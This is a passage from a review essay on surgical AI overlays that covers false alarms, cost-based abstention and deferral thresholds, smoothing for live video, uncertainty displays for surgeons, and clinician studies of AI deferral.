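Only 18 of the 116 flags, or 16%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than 1.8% of familiar operations. Surgeons who see about five false flags for each correct one may start to ignore every flag. A missing flag is more reliable, since only 2 of the 884 operations without one are unfamiliar.

This problem is often hard to see in experiments because they include many unfamiliar cases. Thompson and colleagues' position threshold triggered 23 calls for help, of which 19 (83%) were justified, but the robot would have failed more than half of the trials in the experiment without help. If it would have failed only 20 of 1,000 trials, the same error rates would produce about 18 justified calls and 206 false ones, so only 8% of calls would be justified.

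The same detector's flags would be correct far more often where unfamiliar operations are common. If a surgical team expects to use a new approach in half of its next 40 operations, the detector would flag 18 of the 20 new cases and 2 of the 20 familiar ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. But the team would already know from its schedule which operations used the new approach.

Live video makes false alarms harder to control because the detector checks every frame. At 24 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would produce 864 false alarms in an hour of familiar surgery. The system could warn only after several seconds of video look unfamiliar. This would remove brief false alarms, but not those caused by smoke that lingers for a minute, and it would delay every correct warning by the same few seconds.

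## When should the system withhold its advice?

Withholding every outline in the invented overlay's 20 unfamiliar operations would have prevented three errors but removed 17 correct outlines. Whether to do so depends on how much harm a wrong outline does compared with no outline. Most tests of abstention have used stored records, images or videos, often from other branches of medicine. None of the studies below measured how abstention affects patients during an operation.

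### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a correct outline costs nothing, a wrong one costs *E* and a withheld one costs *W*. If the outline has a probability *p* of being right, showing it costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, while withholding it always costs *W*. Showing is therefore cheaper only when

*p* > 1 − *W*/*E*.

If an error is 20 times as bad as withholding advice, the system should withhold its advice when the probability that it is correct is below 1 − 1/20, or 95%. This is a form of Chow's rule (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the system gives its advice whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

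But the system does have to determine whether *p* is above or below the threshold. At the displayed confidence of 95%, the expected loss from showing the invented outline would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as from withholding it. At the observed accuracy of 85%, it is 0.15 × 20 = 3. At that accuracy, showing the outline would be worthwhile only if the loss from an error were less than about 6.7 times the loss from withholding.

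Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. For a new procedure, they may not even be roughly right. With 17 of 20 outlines correct, the 95% interval for accuracy is 62% to 97%. At this ratio of harms, showing the outline could do anywhere from 0.6 to 7.6 times as much expected harm as withholding it, so 20 operations are too few to show which is better.

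The harm from withholding advice can also change during an operation. A missing outline may matter little while the surgeon is still far from the artery. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which the penalty for withholding varies from case to case. Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose an overlay labels each vessel "artery" or "not artery". If labeling an artery "not artery" is 100 times as bad as withholding the label, the overlay should show "not artery" only when its confidence is above 99%. If labeling another vessel "artery" is five times as bad as withholding, 80% confidence is enough to show "artery".

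### Error against answer rate

A hospital that can't agree on how to weigh wrong answers against withheld ones can instead set a maximum error rate for the answers the system shows. Kompa and colleagues note that developers can convert either rule into the other. To find the threshold, developers sort past cases by confidence, withhold answers step by step starting with the least confident, and plot the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of cases answered.

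Overlay A, from the earlier example, drew 50 outlines at 99% confidence and got 45 right. It drew another 50 at 90% confidence and got 30 right. The table shows the overlay's curve and the total penalty if each error adds 20 points and each withheld outline adds 1.

| Outlines shown | Answer rate | Error rate among those shown | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 25% | 500 |
| The 50 scored 99% | 50% | 10% | 150 |
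| None | 0% | none shown | 100 |

Withholding the less confident half of the outlines reduces the error rate among those shown from 25% to 10%, so the scores are useful for ranking. But a 95% threshold applied to the stated scores would still show the more confident half, even though withholding everything would have a lower expected loss. Logistic recalibration would change the scores to 90% and 60%, and the rule would then withhold both groups. Overlay B gives every outline the same score, so it can only withhold at random, and its error rate stays at 25% on average however many it withholds. If an overlay's most confident outlines were its worst, withholding the others would raise the error rate.

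An error rate means little without the answer rate, because a developer can make almost any system look accurate by having it answer only the easiest cases. Suppose the invented overlay had abstained in 4 of its 20 operations. If those four included all three of its errors, it would have made none in the other 16. If it had abstained at random, an average of 2.4 of the 16 remaining outlines would have been wrong, which is still 15%. Even 16 outlines without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%.

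### Learning to defer

The cost of withholding depends on how well the surgeon would do alone. *Learning to defer* trains a system to predict this as well as its own accuracy. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests calculating the cost of deferring as a penalty if the expert is wrong plus a fixed cost for consulting the expert. If the surgeon's chance of error is *q*, the fixed cost is *b*, and a mistake costs *E* whoever makes it, the system should show its answer when

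1 − *p* < *q* + *b*/*E*.

Suppose *b*/*E* is 1%. In a clear view, an overlay might be right 90% of the time and the surgeon alone 98%. The overlay should then withhold its outline, because its 10% error rate is above the surgeon's 2% plus 1%. In a bloody view, the overlay might be right only 80% of the time, but it should show its outline if the surgeon alone would be right 70% of the time. A rule based only on the overlay's confidence could show the outline in the clear view and withhold it in the bloody one.

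The method needs cases with both the correct answer and the human's answer. When human answers are scarce, developers can try to predict the missing ones. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes training a model on a small set of human answers to predict when the human will be wrong, then applying it to the other cases. The human in that test was simulated. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports results close to those with complete records, using a handful of past decisions per expert. But its ten experts were also simulated, and each was always right on some categories and always wrong on the rest, which makes them more predictable than real surgeons. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed to at most one per case, which saves experts' time but doesn't supply more cases.

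When surgeons are also new to a procedure, there are no past decisions to learn from, and the first ones soon go out of date as the surgeons improve. Suppose the surgeons in the invented example had marked the artery before seeing each outline, so that it could not influence them, and had been right in 18 of the 20 operations. The 95% interval for their accuracy would be 68% to 99%, which almost completely overlaps the overlay's. The surgeons or the overlay would have been wrong in at most five operations, far too few to learn which to trust in which view.

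### When abstention helped

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on stored images of the digestive tract. Five models learned to separate normal from abnormal images using 837 images with the same pixel dimensions. The test used 5,909 images of other sizes to simulate a change of equipment. The system withheld its predictions for the images on which the models' average prediction had the highest entropy.

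| Answer rate | Images answered | Images withheld | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 68.3% |
| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 72.7% |
| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 77.5% |
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 85.2% |

Withholding less confident answers clearly helped, but the system still missed many abnormal images. When it answered on every image, it correctly identified 84.5% of normal images and 46% of abnormal ones. When it answered on only the quarter it was most confident about, those figures rose to 98.5% and 61%. Even that quarter would fail a 95% threshold.

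Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues also tested 73 patients with growths in the larynx. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 100% when the system answered only for the quarter of patients with the highest confidence scores. That quarter was about 18 patients, though, and 18 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with an error rate of up to 15%.

### When abstention made a model look worse

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that detect 25 medical conditions in intensive-care patients. MedFuse, the best of the standard models, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its average AUROC for separating patients with and without a condition was 0.739 when it answered every case, but 0.705 when averaged over a range of answer rates. The AUROC also fell for the other four standard models.

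The researchers blame *class-dependent miscalibration*, in which the reliability of a model's confidence depends on the true answer. MedFuse's average calibration error was 8.9% for patients without a given condition and 49.2% for patients with it. The overall error was only 2.1% because each condition was absent in most patients.

The 49.2% needs careful reading because ordinary calibration doesn't require accuracy within each of these groups. If 10% of patients have a condition, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its error on this measure is 90% for the patients who have the condition. The measure therefore partly reflects how rare a condition is and how poorly the model detects it. A lower AUROC also doesn't prove that more of the remaining answers were wrong. Lechuga López and colleagues found that AUROC fell sharply at extreme thresholds, where nearly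 all the remaining patients had the same true answer.

Patients with a rare condition are still at risk, as an invented example shows. A perfectly calibrated model gives 80 patients a 5% risk, and 4 of them have the condition. It gives another 20 a 60% risk, and 12 of them have it. If the model answers "absent" for the 80 and "present" for the 20, it makes 12 errors and detects 12 of the 16 affected patients. Withholding its answers for the less certain 20 reduces the error rate from 12% to 5%. But the model now misses all four affected patients among the 80 it still classifies, reporting "absent" for each with 95% confidence.

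In surgery, the rare condition might be an artery in an unusual place. The separate thresholds for "artery" and "not artery" would help here, because the system would withhold a "not artery" answer with 95% confidence if that answer required 99%. Temperature scaling doesn't change which cases look most doubtful, and it left MedFuse's average at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764. However, the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant, and the overall calibration error rose to 4.9%.

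### A separate threshold for each organ

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks the organ outlines, or contours, used to plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The model labels the contour on each slice of an MRI scan as acceptable or in need of revision. If the model's uncertainty is above a threshold, a clinician checks the slice instead.

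One study used 31 patients to set an uncertainty threshold for each of seven structures, aiming for the model to catch 98% of the flawed contours among the slices it decided itself, and then tested the thresholds on another 31 patients. The uncertainty score is an entropy scaled from 0 to 1, and each threshold can be converted into the lowest confidence at which the model decides alone.

| Structure | Uncertainty threshold | Equivalent confidence | Slices decided by the model | Flawed contours caught among those slices |
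|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.77 | 77% | 93.5% | 98.1% |
| Rectum | 0.81 | 75% | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| Prostate | 0.92 | 67% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Urethra | 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Prostate, stricter rule | 0.11 | 98.5% | 66.1% | 100% |

Meeting the same performance target required different thresholds because the model's confidence scores were more reliable for some structures than others. For the urethra, the model met the target without withholding anything. Yan and colleagues proposed the stricter rule for the prostate because it is the organ being treated, so a bad contour there can be especially harmful. The stricter rule sent 33.9% of prostate slices to a clinician, instead of 3.2%. If the confidence scores were calibrated, a threshold of 98.5% would be appropriate when an error is nearly 70 times as bad as a review, and 67% when it is three times as bad.

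The researchers created the flawed contours artificially by enlarging, shrinking or shifting approved ones by about two pixels, or by roughening their edges, so real mistakes might be harder to catch. They also made half of the test contours flawed, so the results don't show how many slices clinicians would have to review in practice. For a new operation, setting a separate threshold for each structure would require separate data for each one. To show with 95% confidence that a model catches at least 98% of flawed contours, it must catch all 149 in a test where each comes from a different patient.

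### Timing rules for live video

A surgical overlay has to repeat the decision for every frame, so its outline flickers when the score hovers around the threshold. It also flickers when the model's answer changes. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (Athreya, Melehy and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of surgeons pushing a hollow tube with a camera inside it through the abdominal wall. The model divided the view into 28 sectors and named the tissue in each. When it judged each frame separately, the label changed 66.2 times a minute in each sector, or about 31 times a second across the whole view.

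*Hysteresis* reduces flicker by using a higher threshold for showing an outline than for removing it. The table compares a single threshold of 95% with a rule that shows the outline at 98% and removes it below 95%.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| One threshold | off | on | off | on | on | on | on | off | on | off |
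| Two thresholds | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | off | off | off |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of times the outline appears or disappears from six to two. It also lowers the answer rate, with the outline visible in three frames instead of six. Developers could keep the outline visible for longer by lowering the removal threshold to 92%, but the overlay would then show outlines that fail the 95% cost rule.

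A minimum duration also prevents flicker by ignoring brief changes in the score. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (2026) combines a minimum duration with hysteresis to detect smoke in keyhole surgery. A similar rule, from *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026), counts frames in a sliding window of about 0.4 seconds. An overlay running at 24 frames a second might use such a rule to show the outline when at least eight of the last ten frames pass the threshold, and remove it when three or fewer do. A clear view would have to last eight frames, or 0.33 seconds, before the outline appeared. If the score then fell and stayed low, the outline would remain for seven frames, or 0.29 seconds. An instrument moving at 20 mm a second would travel about 6 mm in that time.

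This delay is separate from the lag of the video itself, for which *TransGHOST* (Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of 100 milliseconds. An overlay can keep up with the picture and still wait a third of a second before showing an outline. In colonoscopy, *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* found that AI systems took a median of 0.48 seconds to mark a polyp after it appeared, and doctors took 2.20 seconds. An extra third of a second would still leave the AI ahead. The delay may matter more when the surgeon is already cutting next to an artery.

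Waiting before showing a mark can remove many false ones. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* reports that more than 90% of false marks last less than half a second. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes an analysis of 111 colonoscopy videos in which ignoring marks that lasted fewer than six frames removed 86% of the false ones. But with thresholds above three frames, the system began to miss real polyps, especially flat ones.

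Doctors may find more precancerous growths when a detection system makes fewer false marks. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two systems in about 3,000 patients. Doctors found growths in 50.4% of patients when they used the system with a 0.6% false-positive rate, 43.4% when they used the one with a 3.2% rate, and 44.3% without AI. The two systems may have differed in other ways, so false marks may not explain the whole gap.

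Stronger smoothing causes longer delays. Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition*, added averages over the previous 2, 8 and 32 seconds to seven models that recognise surgeons' actions in gallbladder videos. False alarms fell from 0.98 to 0.58 per second, but the average delay in recognising an action rose from 6.4 to 9.3 seconds. The models also kept reporting an action for 1.6 seconds after it ended, up from 1.0. Such delays could make an overlay that outlines an artery useless or dangerous.

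Smoothing can also hide an event altogether. In the abdominal-wall study, the strictest smoothing method allowed the labels to move only towards deeper tissue. It cut label changes to 6.1 a minute in each sector, but it missed about 16% of the moments when the deepest layers came into view, compared with about 1% without smoothing. A compromise method cut the changes to 19.5 a minute and missed about 5% of those moments. These methods also used later frames to label earlier ones, so a live overlay could not use them unchanged.

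### Withholding only part of the answer

An overlay can show some structures and withhold others. If its confidence is 98% for a vein, 97% for a nerve and 80% for an artery, a 95% threshold would withhold only the artery. The display would have to indicate that the artery's outline is hidden, because a surgeon could take the missing outline to mean that no artery is there. The system also needs to check whether each structure is in view. *UniSurgSAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing models that outline structures at the surgeon's request will draw an outline even when the requested structure is absent.

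TransGHOST decides for each pixel whether to withhold its output. Nataraj and colleagues designed it to show the tissue behind an instrument during eye surgery, and tested it on recordings of cataract operations on dogs. It fills the hidden area with pixels from earlier frames. If it has no reliable source for a pixel, it marks that pixel instead of inventing tissue, and the surgeon can still see the rest of the picture.

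The system can also give a less specific answer. Athreya and colleagues grouped the peritoneum (the membrane that lines the abdomen), the bowel and the fat inside the abdomen as "peritoneum or deeper". Suppose a model gives these three tissues probabilities of 50%, 25% and 22%. None of them passes a 95% threshold, but together they reach 97%. The system could report that the camera has reached the peritoneum or gone beyond it, which may be what the surgeon most needs to know. This works only if the combined probability is calibrated.

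How much the system withholds should depend on why its confidence is low. If blood covers the artery, the system should withhold the artery's outline and keep showing the vein and nerve. If the surgical approach is new, the high scores for the vein and nerve are suspect too, because the model learned to recognise all three structures from the old view. The system should withhold all three outlines until the hospital has checked them on the new procedure.

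## How should uncertainty be shown to the surgeon?

When an outline disappears, the display should show why, because suctioning away blood won't help if the problem is that the operation is new. When the outline is visible, the display could give a confidence score for each structure, mark the doubtful parts of a boundary, or show how closely the scene resembles the training data. Researchers have studied these displays mainly through surveys and simulations of established operations.

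### High confidence in an unfamiliar scene

A screen might show "Artery: 95%" beside "Scene similarity: 30%". Both figures can be right, because the confidence score compares only the answers available to the model, while the similarity score compares the image with the training images. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, noting that a score averaged from a model's pixel probabilities shows how ambiguous the scene is to the model, not how familiar it is.

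When the similarity score is low, the surgeon should treat the displayed 95% as unverified, though the outline may still be right. Suppose developers had checked an overlay in 1,000 operations and found it right in 950, so a display of 95% was accurate overall. In 20 of those operations the similarity score was low, and the overlay was right in only 17. It was right in 933 of the other 980, or about 95%. A surgeon who sees 95% with low similarity should then expect an accuracy nearer 85%, and even that estimate is based on only 20 cases. If the developers have no such cases, they have no figure to replace the 95%. The surgeon should confirm the artery's position another way, such as with a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow.

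A similarity of 30% also doesn't mean that the outline has a 30% chance of being right, and multiplying the two percentages gives a meaningless number.

| Confidence | Similarity | Likely situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Clear view of a familiar scene | Use the outline with the usual checks |
| Low | High | Familiar scene with hidden or blurred anatomy | Improve the view |
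| High | Low | Unfamiliar scene that resembles one known answer | Confirm the structure independently |
| Low | Low | Unfamiliar scene with no clear answer | Work without the outline |

Khan and colleagues suggest that similarity displays may be partly redundant because some measures of certainty also reveal unfamiliar data. This is more plausible for an ensemble, whose models may give different outputs for an unfamiliar image, than for a score from a single run. Single-run scores can even rise on unfamiliar images, as they did for graspers in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, so an overlay that shows these scores needs a separate signal for familiarity.

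### What 47 neurosurgeons preferred

Khan and colleagues surveyed 47 neurosurgeons with at least a year's experience of endoscopic pituitary surgery. Each surgeon looked at the same still frame with the AI's outlines and five added displays, shown one at a time in random order. They rated each display on five statements, such as whether it was satisfying and whether it showed how accurate the prediction was. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

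| Display | What it showed | Mean satisfaction | Shows accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours over each structure, from dark blue (certain) to yellow-green (doubtful) | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| Scene similarity score | One percentage for how closely the scene matched the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images, with their similarity scores | 3.68 | 3.64 |
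| Saliency map | Colours over the regions most important to the model's answer | 3.62 | 3.53 |

The two certainty displays scored significantly higher than the other three and did not differ significantly from each other. The surgeons also ranked all five displays against the outlines alone. They preferred the similarity score to the outlines alone, but ranked nearest neighbours and the saliency map no better than the outlines.

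Surgeons liked the certainty map because it showed where to be careful. One pointed to the inner border of the carotid artery, where the map showed low certainty and following the outline closely would be dangerous. Others found the colours cluttered and doubted they would help during live surgery. The certainty score was quicker to read but didn't show which part of the outline was doubtful, and some surgeons disliked looking away from the operation to read a legend.

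Several surgeons also didn't know what to do with a percentage. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s and reject it if they scored in the 90s. This is anchoring, where one number changes how a person judges another. The risk to the artery would be the same either way, so a display that gives a percentage should also show the threshold for acting on it.

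Surgeons were more sceptical of the similarity score. They wanted a figure for each structure, and one objected that the model may not measure similarity the way a surgeon would. The nearest-neighbour display could have helped by letting surgeons judge the resemblance themselves, but they found three images at once confusing. They also noted that small anatomical differences can matter a great deal in surgery. One surgeon complained that the saliency map highlighted obvious landmarks rather than the transitional areas, where the danger is greatest.

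These ratings measure preference, and the study did not test whether any display improved decisions. The researchers made up the percentages and colours and added them to the frame with PowerPoint and an image editor. Surgeons still rated the certainty score highest for showing how accurate the prediction was. A real model's certainty score can be high when the outline is wrong, so it could mislead surgeons who take it as a measure of accuracy.

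The survey also provides little evidence about new procedures, because the frame came from an operation the surgeons knew. On a familiar scene, a similarity score adds almost nothing to the certainty score. It might add much more in the first operations with a new approach, when the certainty score is least reliable.

### Effects on trust and performance

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a randomised experiment, tested whether clinicians use this kind of information. Seventy clinicians marked the sella, which holds the pituitary gland, on six video clips, first alone and then with an optional AI outline. Half received a basic overlay. The other half also received labels showing how reliable the outline was, an explanation of the model and details of earlier publications about it. Sixty-four of the 70 clinicians finished.

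On the clip where the AI performed best, median trust was 5.00 out of 7 in both groups. On the clip where it performed worst, median trust fell to 3.67 with the basic overlay and 3.00 with the enhanced one. Lower trust was better there because the AI's outline was poor. The clinicians' own markings were not significantly more accurate in the enhanced group on either clip, but the enhanced group's accuracy varied less on the worst clip. The middle half of its scores spanned 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 in the basic group. The labels may have kept some people from following a bad outline, although the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the explanation.

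*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* reports a 2026 trial with a more realistic task. The researchers first watched surgeons use a prototype in simulated operations and asked them to think aloud. They then refined the interface, including the pedal that controls the overlay and the confidence figures. Nineteen neurosurgeons, 15 of them trainees, then each removed a simulated tumour with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

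| Average score | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance, all surgeons | 19.79 | 17.32 |
| Technical performance, trainees | 19.20 | 16.60 |
| Workload reported by surgeons | 26.42 | 22.26 |

Performance improved and workload increased, both by statistically significant amounts. The trial's summary describes the experts' performance as stable, but the averages in the table imply that the four experts' mean rose from about 20 to 22. Four people are too few to show whether that was a real gain.

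The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of showing confidence. The outlines alone could have produced the better scores, and the extra workload could have come from the outlines, the pedal, the confidence percentages or the novelty of the system. Separating these effects would require a third session in which surgeons used the same outlines without the percentages.

The same research group later used a similar interface in live operations, in a first-in-human study. Khan and colleagues gave surgeons one pedal for the outlines and another for the scores, and displayed the outlines and scores on a secondary monitor so that the main surgical picture stayed unchanged. In tests before the study, the model found 88.0% of the sella's pixels but only 13.6% of the carotid arteries', and a carotid score can't alert surgeons to the parts of the artery that the model missed.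 In the first patient, the system drew the sella, where the surgeon may open the bone, over part of the carotid region. A percentage attached to that outline would have described confidence in the wrong structure. The researchers expanded the training data between operations, and the carotid outlines improved.

### Showing error in surgical navigation

Navigation systems have a longer history of displaying uncertainty. They depend on *registration*, the alignment of the patient's earlier scan with the patient on the operating table. In brain surgery, the alignment can fail as fluid drains and the surgeon removes tissue, an effect called *brain shift*. Geshvadi (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery*, argues that displaying this uncertainty could help surgeons trust navigation again. Surgeons can't always detect a bad registration by eye. *Are Registration Uncertainty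 and Error Monotonically Associated* (2019) explains that two features may no longer line up because the registration is bad or because the tissue has really moved.

Surgeons have done only moderately well at judging alignment from pictures. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier tests on registration, the matching of X-ray images to 3D scans, for robotic spine surgery. Users could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify a registration. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions* reviews four automatic checks that sort registrations into classes such as pass and fail, and warns that a registration can pass despite a small error that matters clinically.

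An estimate in millimetres avoids that problem and can also show how uncertainty differs by direction. *Novel microscope-based visual display and nasopharyngeal registration for auditory brainstem implantation* describes a system that draws ellipses around the instrument's tip and its target, each with a 95% probability of containing the true position. If the errors in two directions are independent and normally distributed, the ellipse extends √5.99, or about 2.45, standard deviations from its centre in each of those directions.

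For example, the error in the tip's position might have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm horizontally and 1 mm vertically. The ellipse would then reach 1.2 mm to each side of the displayed tip and 2.4 mm above and below. An artery 2 mm to the left of the tip would be outside the ellipse, but an artery 2 mm above the tip would be inside. Describing the system as "accurate to 2 mm" would hide this difference.

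Simpson, Ma and colleagues (2006) found in *Using Registration Uncertainty Visualization in a User Study* that showing registration uncertainty helped people find targets in a simple surgical task, with fewer attempts and fewer missed targets. *Computation and visualization of uncertainty in surgical navigation* (2013) tested an uncertainty display for placing screws in the spine. The display did not slow the work or make screw placement less accurate.

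*Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance* (Acherki, Nigay and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that found a larger benefit. It tested four ways of showing instrument-tracking error during a drilling task: a cone, a circle, a gauge and a colour. Showing the error improved accuracy by 24% but increased the time taken by 76%, so a one-minute step would take about 1 minute 46 seconds. The extra time may be worthwhile beside a nerve but wasteful elsewhere. Twenty-four of the 28 participants were not professionals, so surgeons might slow down less. Participants liked the cone and circle best.

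*Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization to support intraoperative decision-making during brain tumor resection* (Geshvadi, Dorent and colleagues) describes a game in which players remove a virtual brain tumour while the software shows where registration is uncertain. Six clinicians and three computer scientists played it. The surgeons preferred displays that emphasised the uncertainty near the probe, and they wanted it given in millimetres. The first preference fits the pituitary surgeons' complaint about having to look away to read a legend. *Visual display for surgical targeting* (Regodić, Bárdosi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that projects the instrument's position and its uncertainty into the eyepieces of the surgical microscope.

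All of these displays depend on an accurate uncertainty estimate. If the estimate is 1 mm where the true error is 4 mm, displaying it clearly makes things worse. *On the Applicability of Registration Uncertainty* (2019) warns that surgeons could place unwarranted confidence in an alignment for this reason. At a minimum, regions with more displayed uncertainty should tend to have larger errors, and developers should check this before surgeons see the display.

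### Numbers, colours, words and sounds

Numbers are compact and allow a clear threshold, while colours can show where on an outline the doubt lies. But the choice of colour scale can hide doubt. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026) describes a system that creates an MRI-like image from ultrasound during brain surgery and marks doubtful areas in red. The strength of the red is proportional to (1 − *c*)^1.5, where *c* is the confidence from 0 to 1.

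| Confidence | Red, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 72% |

The formula keeps most of the image clear and draws attention to the least certain areas. It would work poorly for an artery, because a surgeon who needs 95% confidence could hardly see the difference between 95% and 90%. A scale for arteries should change most sharply around 95%.

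Colours also need a consistent meaning. In the survey of 47 neurosurgeons, dark blue meant high certainty on one map and high importance to the model on another. A surgeon who switched between the two could mistake the region that most influenced an answer for the region where the answer was most reliable.

The ultrasound system also calculates a separate flag for poor input, such as an acoustic shadow where the probe receives no signal. The developers left this flag off the display because it did not predict how large the errors in the image would be. A similarity score should also be tested for whether it predicts errors, since an unfamiliar image can still be easy to label correctly. The poor-input flag may still be worth showing if it reads "No ultrasound signal here", which is true and useful whatever the size of the error. The wording "low confidence" would wrongly suggest that the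 flag predicts error.

Words can convey a reason and an instruction, while a percentage can't. A surgeon would need to respond differently to "Artery outline hidden: view blocked" than to "Artery outline hidden: approach not tested". Vague phrases like "fairly certain" are less useful because people attach different probabilities to them. Sound would reach a surgeon whose eyes are on the operation, but a tone can't easily show which part of a boundary is doubtful, and it would compete with other alarms in the room. These points about words and sound are inferences from how the formats work. The navigation experiments above tested visual displays and did not compare them with speech or tones.

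There is little evidence that any way of showing uncertainty changes surgical decisions. Researchers have developed many such displays for images of nerve fibres in the brain, but Siddiqui, Brouwers and colleagues note the same lack of evidence there. They designed a user study to test whether these displays affect neurosurgeons' choices and confidence.

### Always visible, or only when it matters?

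Surgeons mostly ask for control over the display. In *Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays*, 38 neurosurgeons compared overlays that were always visible, activated by the surgeon, or triggered when an instrument reached a certain position. They preferred to activate the overlay themselves, to limit distraction. For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons. They recommend making lower-rated functions, such as recognising the current step of the operation, available on demand. Anatomy recognition had the highest rating, at 4.57 out of 5. However, 42 of the 53 surgeons had never used AI during surgery, so most were predicting what they would want.

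There are good reasons to show uncertainty only when it should change what the surgeon does. If the threshold for relying on an outline is 95%, a fall from 99% to 96% requires no action, and reporting it takes the surgeon's attention. The surgeon may also stop noticing changes in a figure that is always on the screen. The right moment to show uncertainty depends on the operation. In the live pituitary study, surgeons used the overlay just before opening the bone and the membrane beneath it, when they would normally check their position with other tools.

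On-demand display doesn't remove the burden, though. The surgeons in the crossover trial controlled the overlay with a pedal, and their workload still rose.

A stronger objection is that surgeons must suspect a problem before they ask about it, and a silent failure gives them no reason to. An automatic warning avoids this only if its trigger works. A trigger based on the confidence score would have been useless in the invented series of 20 operations, because the score stayed at 95% throughout. The lack of a warning might even have reassured the surgeons. Displaying the score continuously requires no trigger, but it would not have helped them either.

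The best arrangement probably depends on how quickly the information changes. Whether developers have tested the system on a procedure is usually settled before the first incision, so a short notice such as "approach not tested" could stay on the screen throughout without distracting the surgeon much. The doubtful parts of a boundary change with every camera movement, and are better shown only when the surgeon presses a pedal or an instrument comes close to the artery. If the system withholds an outline, it should display a notice immediately and keep it on the screen until the outline returns. None of the studies above tested this combination.

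A pedal also lets surgeons make their own judgement before turning on the overlay, as Khan and colleagues suggest, which would reduce anchoring. If the surgeon also marked the artery's position first, the hospital could collect the human answers that learning to defer requires from the first patient of a new procedure.

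## What do clinicians do when the AI declines to advise?

Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation. They collect clinicians' answers to a set of cases without AI, then use those answers wherever the AI would have abstained. This assumes that a clinician who reads "the model defers to you" decides as if there were no AI. Learning to defer makes the same assumption, because its rule for when to abstain uses the error rate of a surgeon working alone. If the message changes that error rate, the system may withhold advice in the wrong cases. The relevant experiments involved hospital doctors making treatment decisions on written cases and volunteers sorting pictures, and none involved surgery.

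### An experiment with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. They worked on 45 written cases adapted from real patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids).

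Each clinician completed nine cases in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some. When the system withheld a prediction from the second group, it displayed "the model defers to you" but still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

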